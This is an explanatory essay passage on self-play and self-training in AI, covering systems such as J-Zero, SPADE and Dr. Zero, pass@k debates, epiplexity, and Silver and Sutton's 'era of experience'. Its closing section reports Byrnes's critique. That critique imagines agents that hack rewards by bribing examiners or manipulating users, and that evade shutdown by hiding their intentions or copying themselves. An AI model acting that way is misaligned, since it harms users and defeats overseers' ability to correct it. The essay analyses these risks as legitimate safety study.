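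The next table gives the results for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. G-Zero, another self-training system, uses hints from the Challenger instead of a judge.

| Method | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks | Progress over rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 | – |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 | Peaked at round 2 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 | Peaked at round 2 |
| J-Zero with a fixed Judge | 52.7 | 16.4 | Levelled off after round 3 |
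| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 | Still improving at round 10 |

Updating the Judge helped most on open-ended tasks, where it added 4.4 points. But even with a fixed Judge, J-Zero scored 3.1 points higher than R-Zero on checkable tasks, about two thirds of the full system's lead. The Judge started as an existing 8-billion-parameter model that other researchers had built to predict which answers people prefer. So despite its "zero data" label, J-Zero relied on a good deal of human judgement that neither R-Zero nor G-Zero had.

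Ten rounds is also a short training run. The Solver makes 15 updates per round, or 150 in all, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Chu and colleagues have shown that a changing judge delays the plateau, but their runs were too short to show whether it removes the plateau entirely.

Two other systems use outside text to keep the problems varied and the answers accurate. In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) have a model write whole training environments as code, such as a word-guessing game with its own rules and scoring, along with a hint for each. The model's reward for designing an environment is the solver's success rate with the hint minus its success rate without it. If the solver succeeds 80% of the time with the hint and 30% without it, the reward is 0.5. The reward is zero if the environment is impossible or the solver always completes it, because the hint makes no difference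 in either case.

The 30-billion-parameter version of the system beat the best alternative that used a fixed set of environments by an average of 5.3 points on eight tests of mathematics, science, code and reasoning. Liu and colleagues found it critical to base the environments on documents from a pretraining corpus. They argue that a model without such material can't set challenges beyond its own knowledge and tends to amplify its own errors.

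In *Dr. Zero*, Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026) let a model write questions with the help of a search engine and then train on them. The model used no practice questions written by people, though it searched pages that people had written. The 3-billion-parameter version answered 32.6% of test questions correctly on average, against 32.7% for Search-R1, which was trained on people's questions. At 7 billion parameters, Dr. Zero scored 37.2% and Search-R1 scored 38.4%. Dr. Zero did better than Search-R1 on questions that need one fact and usually worse on those that combine several.

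### No human text: programs as training data

Every system so far in this section depends on pretraining. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) replaced that stage too. The system has two small networks that start with random weights. A *generator* writes computer programs, and a *learner* tries to predict their output one byte at a time.

The programming language has eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts for common combinations of them. Every string of instructions runs, so the generator can't make a syntax error. The program `+[.++]` adds 1 to a memory cell, then repeatedly prints the cell and adds 2. Its output is 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on. Apart from limits on time and memory, the language can express any pattern a computer can produce.

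The hard part is deciding which programs make good lessons. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding output that the learner found hard to predict, but random bytes are always hard to predict and teach nothing. They settled on a reward based on the learner's recent progress. Leaving out a scaling factor, it is

$$r(y) = \left|\, g(y) \cdot \Delta\theta \,\right|$$

Here $g(y)$ is the gradient, the direction in which training on output $y$ would push the learner's weights, and $\Delta\theta$ is the change in those weights over the second half of training so far. The gradient is close to zero if the learner has already mastered a pattern, and it is unlikely to line up with $\Delta\theta$ if the output is noise. The reward is high for patterns that extend the learner's recent progress.

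The team then tested the learner on text, images, sound, music, DNA and computer code that it had not been trained on. They measured its predictions in bits per byte, where lower is better and guessing evenly among all 256 possible bytes scores 8. These figures come from averaging the predictions of four of the smallest models, which have a million parameters each.

| Data | Learner trained by self-play | Learner trained on random programs |
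|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 7.75 |
| Source code in C | 4.16 | 7.92 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 7.09 |
| Human DNA | 2.29 | 3.02 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

The DNA file uses only eight symbols, so a learner that picked up only this would need 3 bits per symbol. The learner trained on random programs needed about that many, while the one trained by self-play had learned to find some further structure. Neither could predict random bytes, as expected.

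The comparison with random programs is the best evidence that the generator matters, because both methods used the same programming language. Within 512 rounds, the generator wrote programs that printed Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. Cowsik and colleagues found none of these among 164 million random programs. The learner could also do some simple tasks, such as reversing a string of bytes, from examples in its input without further training.

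Loss on natural data fell predictably as the team used more computing power $C$. They fitted the curve

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $E$ is the level at which the loss eventually stops falling. For web text, $\alpha$ was 0.123, so ten times as much computing removes about 25% of the loss above that level. Published exponents for models trained on real text range from 0.048 to 0.099, or about 10–20%. The curve for self-play is therefore at least as steep, but this doesn't mean the learner is as good. It is approaching a much worse final level, because no amount of practice with programs can teach it what English words mean or what the capital of France is.

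Large language models trained on text typically need less than 1 bit per byte, far less than the 5.34 needed by the small learner in the table. Even a predictor based only on how often each character occurs in English needs about 5. Bigger learners did better, but all had fewer than 25 million parameters, and DeepSeek-V3-Base has about 27,000 times that number. A learner trained on strings from random artificial grammars also beat self-play on text and code, though self-play was much better on images and sound.

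Natural data also had a small influence on the result. The team never trained on it but chose settings such as the learning rate by checking the loss on web text and DNA.

Self-play might be more useful as preparation for ordinary training. When Cowsik and colleagues continued training a 24-million-parameter self-play learner on real images, it levelled off after 421 million tokens, compared with 588 million for a network that started from random weights. For recorded sounds, the figures were 320 million and 496 million. Most of the advantage had disappeared by the end of training, and these figures exclude the self-play itself, which used up to 34 billion tokens. However, one self-play model can be the starting point for many others, and in this study it was used for images, sound and text.

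### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Since almost all of these systems start from a pretrained model, it isn't obvious how much reinforcement learning teaches them. It might give a model new abilities, or it might only make the model do reliably what it could already do now and then. Researchers try to tell the difference with *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of $k$ tries. If each try succeeds independently with probability $p$, then for a single problem

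$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has ten problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves each of them in 10% of its tries. Afterwards, it solves six every time and never solves the other four.

| Tries per problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 60% |
| 8 | 57% | 60% |
| 9 | 61% | 60% |
| 100 | More than 99.9% | 60% |

With one try, training has made the model six times as good. With nine or more, the untrained model solves more of the test.

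Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported this kind of crossover in 2025, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared pretrained models with versions further trained with reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The versions with reinforcement learning did better when $k$ was small, but the pretrained models overtook them when $k$ was large. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning mostly made good solutions more likely, while narrowing the range of problems a model could solve at all. Learning from a stronger model's solutions, in contrast, extended that range.

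The GRPO formula makes this result plausible, because a question the model never solves has no effect on training. AlphaGo's developers had seen something similar when reinforcement learning made their policy network a stronger player but a worse guide for the search. The pass@k study's conclusion also fits the results of *Absolute Zero*, where the gains depended on the base model. Four researchers, including Yang Yue, worked on both papers.

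However, a large $k$ can overstate a pretrained model's ability. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Lucky guesses can't explain the programming results, where a solution has to pass tests. Yue and colleagues also read some of the reasoning on hard mathematics problems and found valid solutions among the correct answers.

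The main reply to the study is that its models hadn't trained for long enough. In *ProRL*, also from 2025, a team at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some puzzles that the starting model failed no matter how many tries it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, and on some mathematics problems the range of solutions still narrowed.

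These results are compatible. A pretrained model has seen an enormous amount of school and contest mathematics, so short training can bring out many abilities it already has. It has seen less of an unfamiliar kind of puzzle, so it has more to learn. NVIDIA's starting model had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, though, so the experiment shows what longer training adds to a model that can already reason.

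The difference between reliability and ability also becomes less clear in long arguments. Suppose a proof takes 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in 23,000 tries. If training raises the rate to 99.9%, the model will complete the proof in more than a third of its tries. In principle the model could already write the proof before training, but nobody would have seen it do so.

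### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Language models have since found proofs that were not in any training data. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), the company's model Claude found the proof. It is 17 million lines of Lean code, and the Lean community certified it as correct the next day.

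Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three manuscripts a day later because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. According to Xena, about 45% of the manuscripts have computer-checkable proofs.

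These discoveries are strong evidence that a model trained on human text can go beyond what people already know. But they still depended on human data. Claude and OpenAI's models began with human text, as DeepSeek-R1-Zero did, and the human mathematics they learned from is a much larger starting point than the games that AlphaGo imitated.

Little is publicly known about the role of reinforcement learning. When OpenAI announced its gold-medal score at the 2025 olympiad, OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei credited advances in general-purpose reinforcement learning and in using more computing power to answer each question. Measuring how much reinforcement learning contributed to the 2026 results would require testing versions of the same models from before that training on the same problems, with a comparable number of tries.

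People also chose the problems. OpenAI's model worked through a list it was given, and the Riemann hypothesis had already been famous for more than 160 years. Alpöge guided Claude's approach for much of the work until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

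## Arguments about where the knowledge comes from and how far the method reaches

The Riemann hypothesis follows from the axioms of mathematics, and the result of a perfectly played game of Go follows from the rules. In a sense, Claude and AlphaZero only worked out what was already true. AlphaZero started with a short list of rules and no games, so it isn't obvious where the knowledge in its network came from.

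### How self-play can add information

One standard measure of information is Kolmogorov complexity, $K(x)$, the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$. If a program $f$ turns $x$ into $f(x)$, then

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$$

where $c$ is a fixed constant. Let $x$ be the rules of chess and $f$ AlphaZero's training procedure. Both have short descriptions, so by this measure the trained network contains very little information, even though its weights take up megabytes. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that Claude Shannon's theory of information, which is based on probabilities, leads to the same strange conclusion. The random numbers in self-play make no real difference, because a computer can generate them from a short seed.

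The inequality is correct, but it ignores how long programs take to run. A few lines of code could play perfect Go by trying every possible continuation, so by Kolmogorov's measure they contain everything there is to know about the game. But with about $10^{170}$ positions to consider, the program would never finish choosing its first move. AlphaZero's network judges a position in a fraction of a second. Training uses thousands of hours of computing to work out consequences of the rules and stores them in a form the program can use during a game.

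Finzi and colleagues propose a measure, *epiplexity*, that takes this into account. Among all the programs $P$ that can run within a time limit $T$, find the one that minimises

$$|P| + E\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to record the data $X$ using the program's predictions. For the best program, the first term is the epiplexity, or learnable structure, and the second is the randomness that remains.

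A thousand coin flips have almost no epiplexity, because no program can do better than a very short one that gives heads and tails equal probability on every flip. The sequence 010101… also has almost none, because a very short program predicts it perfectly. A large collection of chess games has more, because a longer program that contains some information about chess predicts the moves better, which makes up for its length.

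The team used cellular automata to test whether computation can create learnable structure. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells holding 0 or 1, and at each step a fixed rule set every cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. The team started from random rows, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

| Rule | What happened in training | Epiplexity | Remaining randomness |
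|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model quickly learned a simple pattern | Low | Low |
| 30 | The model made no progress | Low | High |
| 54 | The model kept improving with more computing | High | Medium |

The three rules are equally short and take the same amount of computing to run, but only one produced much that a model could learn. So computation can create useful information for a limited learner, but isn't guaranteed to. Go evidently resembles rule 54 more than rule 30. Finzi and colleagues also caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a model picks up, and that this structure may not help with a particular task.

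Epiplexity can also help check whether a self-training language model is still learning. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applied it to a system like Absolute Zero, in which a model writes programming puzzles and solves them. Over nine rounds, the rewards followed a steady trend while the epiplexity of the puzzles went up and down. A change in rewards alone is therefore poor evidence that the model is learning anything new from the puzzles.

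### One bit per game, or a target for every move

AlphaGo Zero learns from the result of each game and from the probabilities its search assigns to possible moves at each turn. Each result is a win or a loss, so it provides at most 1 bit of information. The results of the 4.9 million games in the three-day run therefore provided at most 0.6 megabytes.

The search targets are much richer. Picking out one of 362 possible moves takes $\log_2 362 \approx 8.5$ bits, or about 1,275 bits over a game of 150 moves. The network learns less than this in practice because it already predicts much of the target. In the earlier example with two moves, the network gave them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the search changed these to 0.25 and 0.75. The size of that correction is

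$$0.25\log_2\frac{0.25}{0.7} + 0.75\log_2\frac{0.75}{0.3} \approx 0.62 \text{ bits}$$

If the search had agreed with the network exactly, the correction would have been zero.

The facts about Go come from finished games and from lines of search that reach the end of a game. Further searches carry these facts back to earlier positions. The training targets that search produces aren't an independent source, because they depend on the network's own estimates.

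A language model trained only on whether its answers are right gets at most 1 bit per answer, however long the answer is. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the average is

$$-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A pass-or-fail result carries 1 bit of information at a success rate of 50%, but only 0.08 bits at 1%. It therefore makes sense that training for AlphaProof and AlphaNIST concentrated on problems the systems could sometimes solve. Pretraining provides much denser feedback, because every token of text is a target.

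### How much did people build in?

The rules were not the only thing AlphaZero started with. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, describes any thinking system, living or artificial, with the formula

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

Here $a$ stands for built-in algorithms, $r$ for built-in ways of representing information, $k$ for built-in knowledge, and $e$ for experience. In a true blank slate, $r$ and $k$ would be zero and $a$ would be minimal, perhaps just a rule for adjusting weights in response to rewards.

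DeepMind's programmers gave AlphaGo Zero tree search, the rules of Go, the shape of the board and convolutional layers, which help a network recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board. Leaving Go's symmetries out of AlphaZero also took human knowledge, because the programmers had to know that chess lacks them.

Marcus compares AlphaGo Zero with DeepMind's 2015 system for Atari games. That system was closer to a blank slate because it learned from screen pixels and the score, without rules or tree search. Marcus guesses that DeepMind tried it on Go, that it failed, and that DeepMind didn't report the failure. If the Atari system couldn't have mastered Go, AlphaGo Zero would owe part of its success to its extra structure.

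Marcus also predicted that a single system that played both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either of the separate systems had. Less than two years later, DeepMind published MuZero, which plays both.

| | Atari system (2015) | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Atari | Go | Go, chess, shogi | Go, chess, shogi, Atari |
| Convolutional network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
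| Tree search | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exact rules inside the search | No search | Yes | Yes | No |

The prediction was only partly right. MuZero needed an extra component, a learned model of the game, but this replaced the rules AlphaZero had used in its search. From AlphaGo Zero to MuZero, DeepMind removed knowledge of particular games and kept the general-purpose parts of the design, while increasing the number of games one design could play. Marcus's criticism therefore describes well what DeepMind's programs owed to their design, but it gives weaker support for building in more knowledge of each problem.

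AlphaGo Zero's ratings support his view that search is important, because its network was about 2,100 Elo points weaker when it played without search. But not every complex board game requires search. Ataraxos learned Stratego without searching during training, and it won its first Barrage match without searching during play either.

Marcus was also right to doubt that success at Go would carry over to every kind of problem. He expected AlphaZero's methods to suffice for two-player games with no chance or hidden information, but said Diplomacy would also require an understanding of other people. Programs that learned Diplomacy from scratch later settled on conventions that didn't work with players trained on human games.

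### Silver and Sutton's era of experience

Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, are more optimistic. They argue in their 2025 chapter that AI systems have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong system. They add that new theorems and technologies can't be in that data, because nobody has discovered them yet.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience", by David Silver and Richard Sutton, argues that a fixed program for producing synthetic data would not overcome the limits of human data, because a system that keeps improving will outgrow it. An agent that learns from its own actions gets harder material as it improves, as AlphaZero did by playing stronger versions of itself.

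The evidence for this is mixed. AlphaGeometry did very well after training on a fixed supply of random theorems, but most of its successor's failures came from gaps in the geometry language it used, which is the sort of limit Silver and Sutton have in mind. J-Zero also kept improving for longer when its judge continued to learn. Experience that grows with the learner can still leave the same gaps, though, as KataGo's self-play produced new games for years without teaching it to recognise ringed groups in danger.

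Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from the consequences of an action instead of an expert's opinion beforehand. In one of their examples, an agent rewarded by an expert's rating of a cake recipe can't learn that a recipe the expert dislikes would taste good. It can learn this if the reward comes from people who have eaten the cake, since they are still judging quality but are basing their judgment on the result.

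They make a similar argument about reasoning. A system trained to reason like people 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond these ideas by experimenting, and an agent would have to do the same. This is a good argument for learning from the real world, but a weaker one for learning in simulation, because a simulator built 300 years ago would also have followed Newton's laws.

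Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning mastered simulated problems with precise rewards but didn't extend to open-ended problems in the real world, and researchers turned to human data because it covered such a wide range of tasks. They expect agents that use computers and reason in language to close this gap. But the two systems they cite as early signs of the change, AlphaProof and DeepSeek's reasoning models, both started from human text. They are evidence that learning from experience works well after learning from people, but not that experience alone can produce a general system.

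### Sutton's objection to synthetic data

In 2026 Sutton called the industry's growing use of synthetic data "a big mistake". According to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data…*, his two main examples were synthetic data about other people's minds and simulations of the physical world. He also objected that someone has to decide what data to generate, which brings human judgement back in.

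Sequoia Capital's page for the podcast where he said this, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, summarises the underlying idea as the "big world hypothesis". It holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's picture of it will always be approximate and need constant updating.

Synthetic data is meant to solve a real shortage. The Next Web cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that AI companies will use up the stock of public human-written text, about 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model on about 400 billion synthetic tokens, and NVIDIA has released a synthetic dataset of about 10 trillion.

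Synthetic text can also cause a problem called *model collapse*, in which models trained repeatedly on their own output get worse. Suppose a word appears once in every 1,000 words of human text, and a model writes a sample of 1,000 words. There is a 37% chance that the sample won't include the word. If it doesn't, a second model trained only on that sample might never use the word, and later models trained on the second one's output might not either.

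A 2024 study by Shumailov and colleagues found this kind of decline. But Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found that models collapse when synthetic data replaces the human data, and not when it is added to the human data. In the example, the rare word would stay in the training data because the original text would still be there. AlphaFold 2's developers did something similar when they mixed measured structures with predicted ones.

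Sutton's objection doesn't apply to Go, which can be simulated exactly, and it is weak in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. It is much stronger for physical tasks, although an incomplete simulator can still be useful. For example, NVIDIA's IndustReal learned a few assembly skills in simulation that then worked on real robots.

Other people's minds are harder still to learn about this way, and rustj's *The Shape of the Ask* presents them as a difficulty for the era of experience too. In Hanabi, agents that practised with copies of themselves developed signals that strangers couldn't follow, but in Overcooked, practising with a varied group of artificial partners was enough. Whether artificial partners are good enough seems to depend on how much the task relies on conventions that can be learned only from real people.

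### Can a model trained on human text discover anything new?

Silver and Sutton argue that imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman intelligence in many important fields. They also make the stronger claim that language models, as companies had been training them, "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge".

There was already a theoretical reason to doubt the stronger claim. Finzi and colleagues quote an example from Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, about predicting the word that names the culprit in a murder mystery. To predict it well, a model has to solve the crime from the clues. The author didn't have to, and may have chosen the murderer before writing the rest.

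In one experiment, a model was trained to predict random sequences of 512 symbols. A table of probabilities determined which symbol was likely to follow which, and the model was given only part of the table. It learned to use that part and to estimate the rest from the sequence so far. The program that generated the sequences had the whole table, so it never had to estimate anything. A model can therefore learn a skill that played no part in producing its training data, though this doesn't mean that it can prove a new theorem.

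Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis in autumn 2026 shows that a model that starts from human text can go beyond existing human knowledge. Silver and Sutton could reply that companies now also train such models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, which the two researchers regard as learning from experience. The proof would then be compatible with their weaker claim and may even support their case for reinforcement learning, depending on how much that training contributed to Claude's ability.

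Silver took a stronger position than this in April 2026, when he told WIRED (*The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*) that he expected attempts to build superintelligence from language models to fail, because the models learn from human intelligence instead of building their own. He called human data "a kind of fossil fuel" that had provided a shortcut. Mathematics is only one field, and an unusually favourable one, so he may yet be right about superintelligence. But dependence on human text is no longer a good reason to think language models can't make major discoveries.

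### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver has started a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue the alternative. The London company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. It was the largest seed round, or first major investment round, that any European company had raised. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, is an investor and is helping the company get access to the country's largest AI supercomputers. In June the company chose Google Cloud to provide its computing, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*.

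Three of the six people who joined as "cofounders" in September had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, so they have first-hand experience of a problem the new company will face. AlphaStar played far worse when it was trained without human games.

The boldest description of the plan comes from an investor, the venture capital firm Sequoia. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin write that the company's "superlearner" will have "No pre-training. No imitation." It is supposed to discover everything through its own experience, from basic movements to major scientific advances, and might also rediscover language and mathematics.

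Ineffable doesn't appear to have published any technical results yet, so there is no direct evidence for or against these claims. The closest published experiment is probably the one that trained a small network only on computer programs written by another network. The small network was far worse at predicting text than models trained on text.

Rediscovering language is an especially doubtful way to learn to talk to people, because the meanings of English words are conventions that a system can't learn by practicing without people. Scientific facts are similarly hard to learn this way. AlphaZero could learn so much from self-play because the rules of Go determine everything about the game. But a simulated world contains only the physics its designers put in, so a system needs measurements to learn new facts about nature.

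This is less of a problem for Silver and Sutton's original proposal, which allows agents to learn from conversations and experiments. They say that experience and human data aren't opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience, and that experience includes people. A superlearner could therefore avoid pretraining and still learn a great deal from humans.

Sutton has also founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. The Next Web reports that within five to ten years the company hopes to build a system that has a trillion parameters, never stops learning and runs on 20 watts. Both men now have a financial interest in the approach they recommend.

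### Putting everything into the reward

A system that learns without human examples or ratings has only its reward to indicate what people want. This is enough in Go, where only winning matters. Robot assembly is slightly harder, and AlphaNIST's designers added a penalty for violent movements. For an assistant that acts in the world, the list of things to avoid would be endless. A language model's training text includes a great deal about what people object to, but training only on a reward gives a system no reason to avoid harms that the reward leaves out.

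Silver and Sutton suggest letting users adjust the reward. A neural network would combine measurements from the world into a reward that fits the user's goal. For example, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or on an exam result for one who wants to learn Spanish. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the system would use these reports to correct the reward.

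There are therefore two levels of learning. The agent learns to increase its reward, and the reward changes to increase the user's satisfaction. Silver and Sutton argue that a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of independent learning in this way. For example, if an agent told to make paperclips began to cause distress, the reward would change before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that this can't guarantee the agent's goals will match people's, and Silver said in a podcast that the idea still needs an enormous amount of research.

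Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on agents of this kind, agrees in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that powerful AI will probably learn mainly through reinforcement learning, but thinks this plan would fail. Byrnes first considers what would maximise the suggested rewards. An agent could raise the user's step count by attaching their fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or by forcing them to exercise. It could raise the user's Spanish exam score by bribing the examiner. If the reward included the user's satisfaction, the agent could threaten or manipulate the user into reporting a higher level.

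Adjusting the reward doesn't solve this, in his view. He imagines a system that chooses the weights $w_i$ for a hundred measurements $x_i$:

$$r = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{100}x_{100}$$

A clever way of choosing weights doesn't help if every choice leads a sufficiently capable agent to do something terrible. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) adds that such failures are likely to recur because programmers have to write reward functions in code rather than describe what they want in ordinary language.

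The usual response to a bad reward is to stop the agent, change the reward and train it again. Byrnes accepts that this works today. When an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect points by circling, its designers could change the reward or the course. But an agent good enough at planning would treat a possible shutdown as one more obstacle. It could hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere before anyone noticed a problem, and then it would be too late to correct it.

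Even a perfect reward function might not be enough, because an agent makes plans using its learned estimate of future rewards. Byrnes gives the example of a person who never takes an addictive drug because they have learned to value other things, even though their brain's reward system would respond strongly to it. KataGo is a harmless example of the same gap between reward and estimate. Its reward for winning was exactly right, but its network still misjudged ringed groups. KataGo's developers could train it further after it lost, but Byrnes worries about plans that leave no opportunity for a second attempt.

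The first part of his argument is well supported. A user's satisfaction score would be open to the same reward hacking that led DeepSeek to avoid learned judges in reasoning tasks. His prediction that a powerful agent of this kind would almost certainly only pretend to be kind is much less certain, because nobody has built such an agent and the prediction depends on how it would generalise from its training. But Silver and Sutton's plan depends on the agent leaving the feedback channel alone, and they don't explain why it would do so once it could interfere with it.

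Byrnes thinks language models are safer in one respect. Much of their behaviour comes from human writing, so he takes a model's apparent kindness as some evidence that it is real. An agent that only observes people would learn what they want without necessarily caring. If he is right, removing human examples would remove a source of both ordinary decency and error.

One possible fix is to reward only short-term results, such as improvements in the user's fitness over the next hour. Byrnes thinks this might reduce the danger, but it would also give up the long-term planning that makes these agents attractive. Silver and Sutton themselves warn that people would have fewer chances to intervene if agents acted alone for long periods, and that less humanlike reasoning could be harder to interpret.

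They do see one natural safeguard in the time that real-world experiments take. A drug trial can't finish overnight, however good the system that designed the drug. That would slow down an agent that learned from real experiments, but not one that learned mostly in a simulator, where thousands of copies could practise at once.
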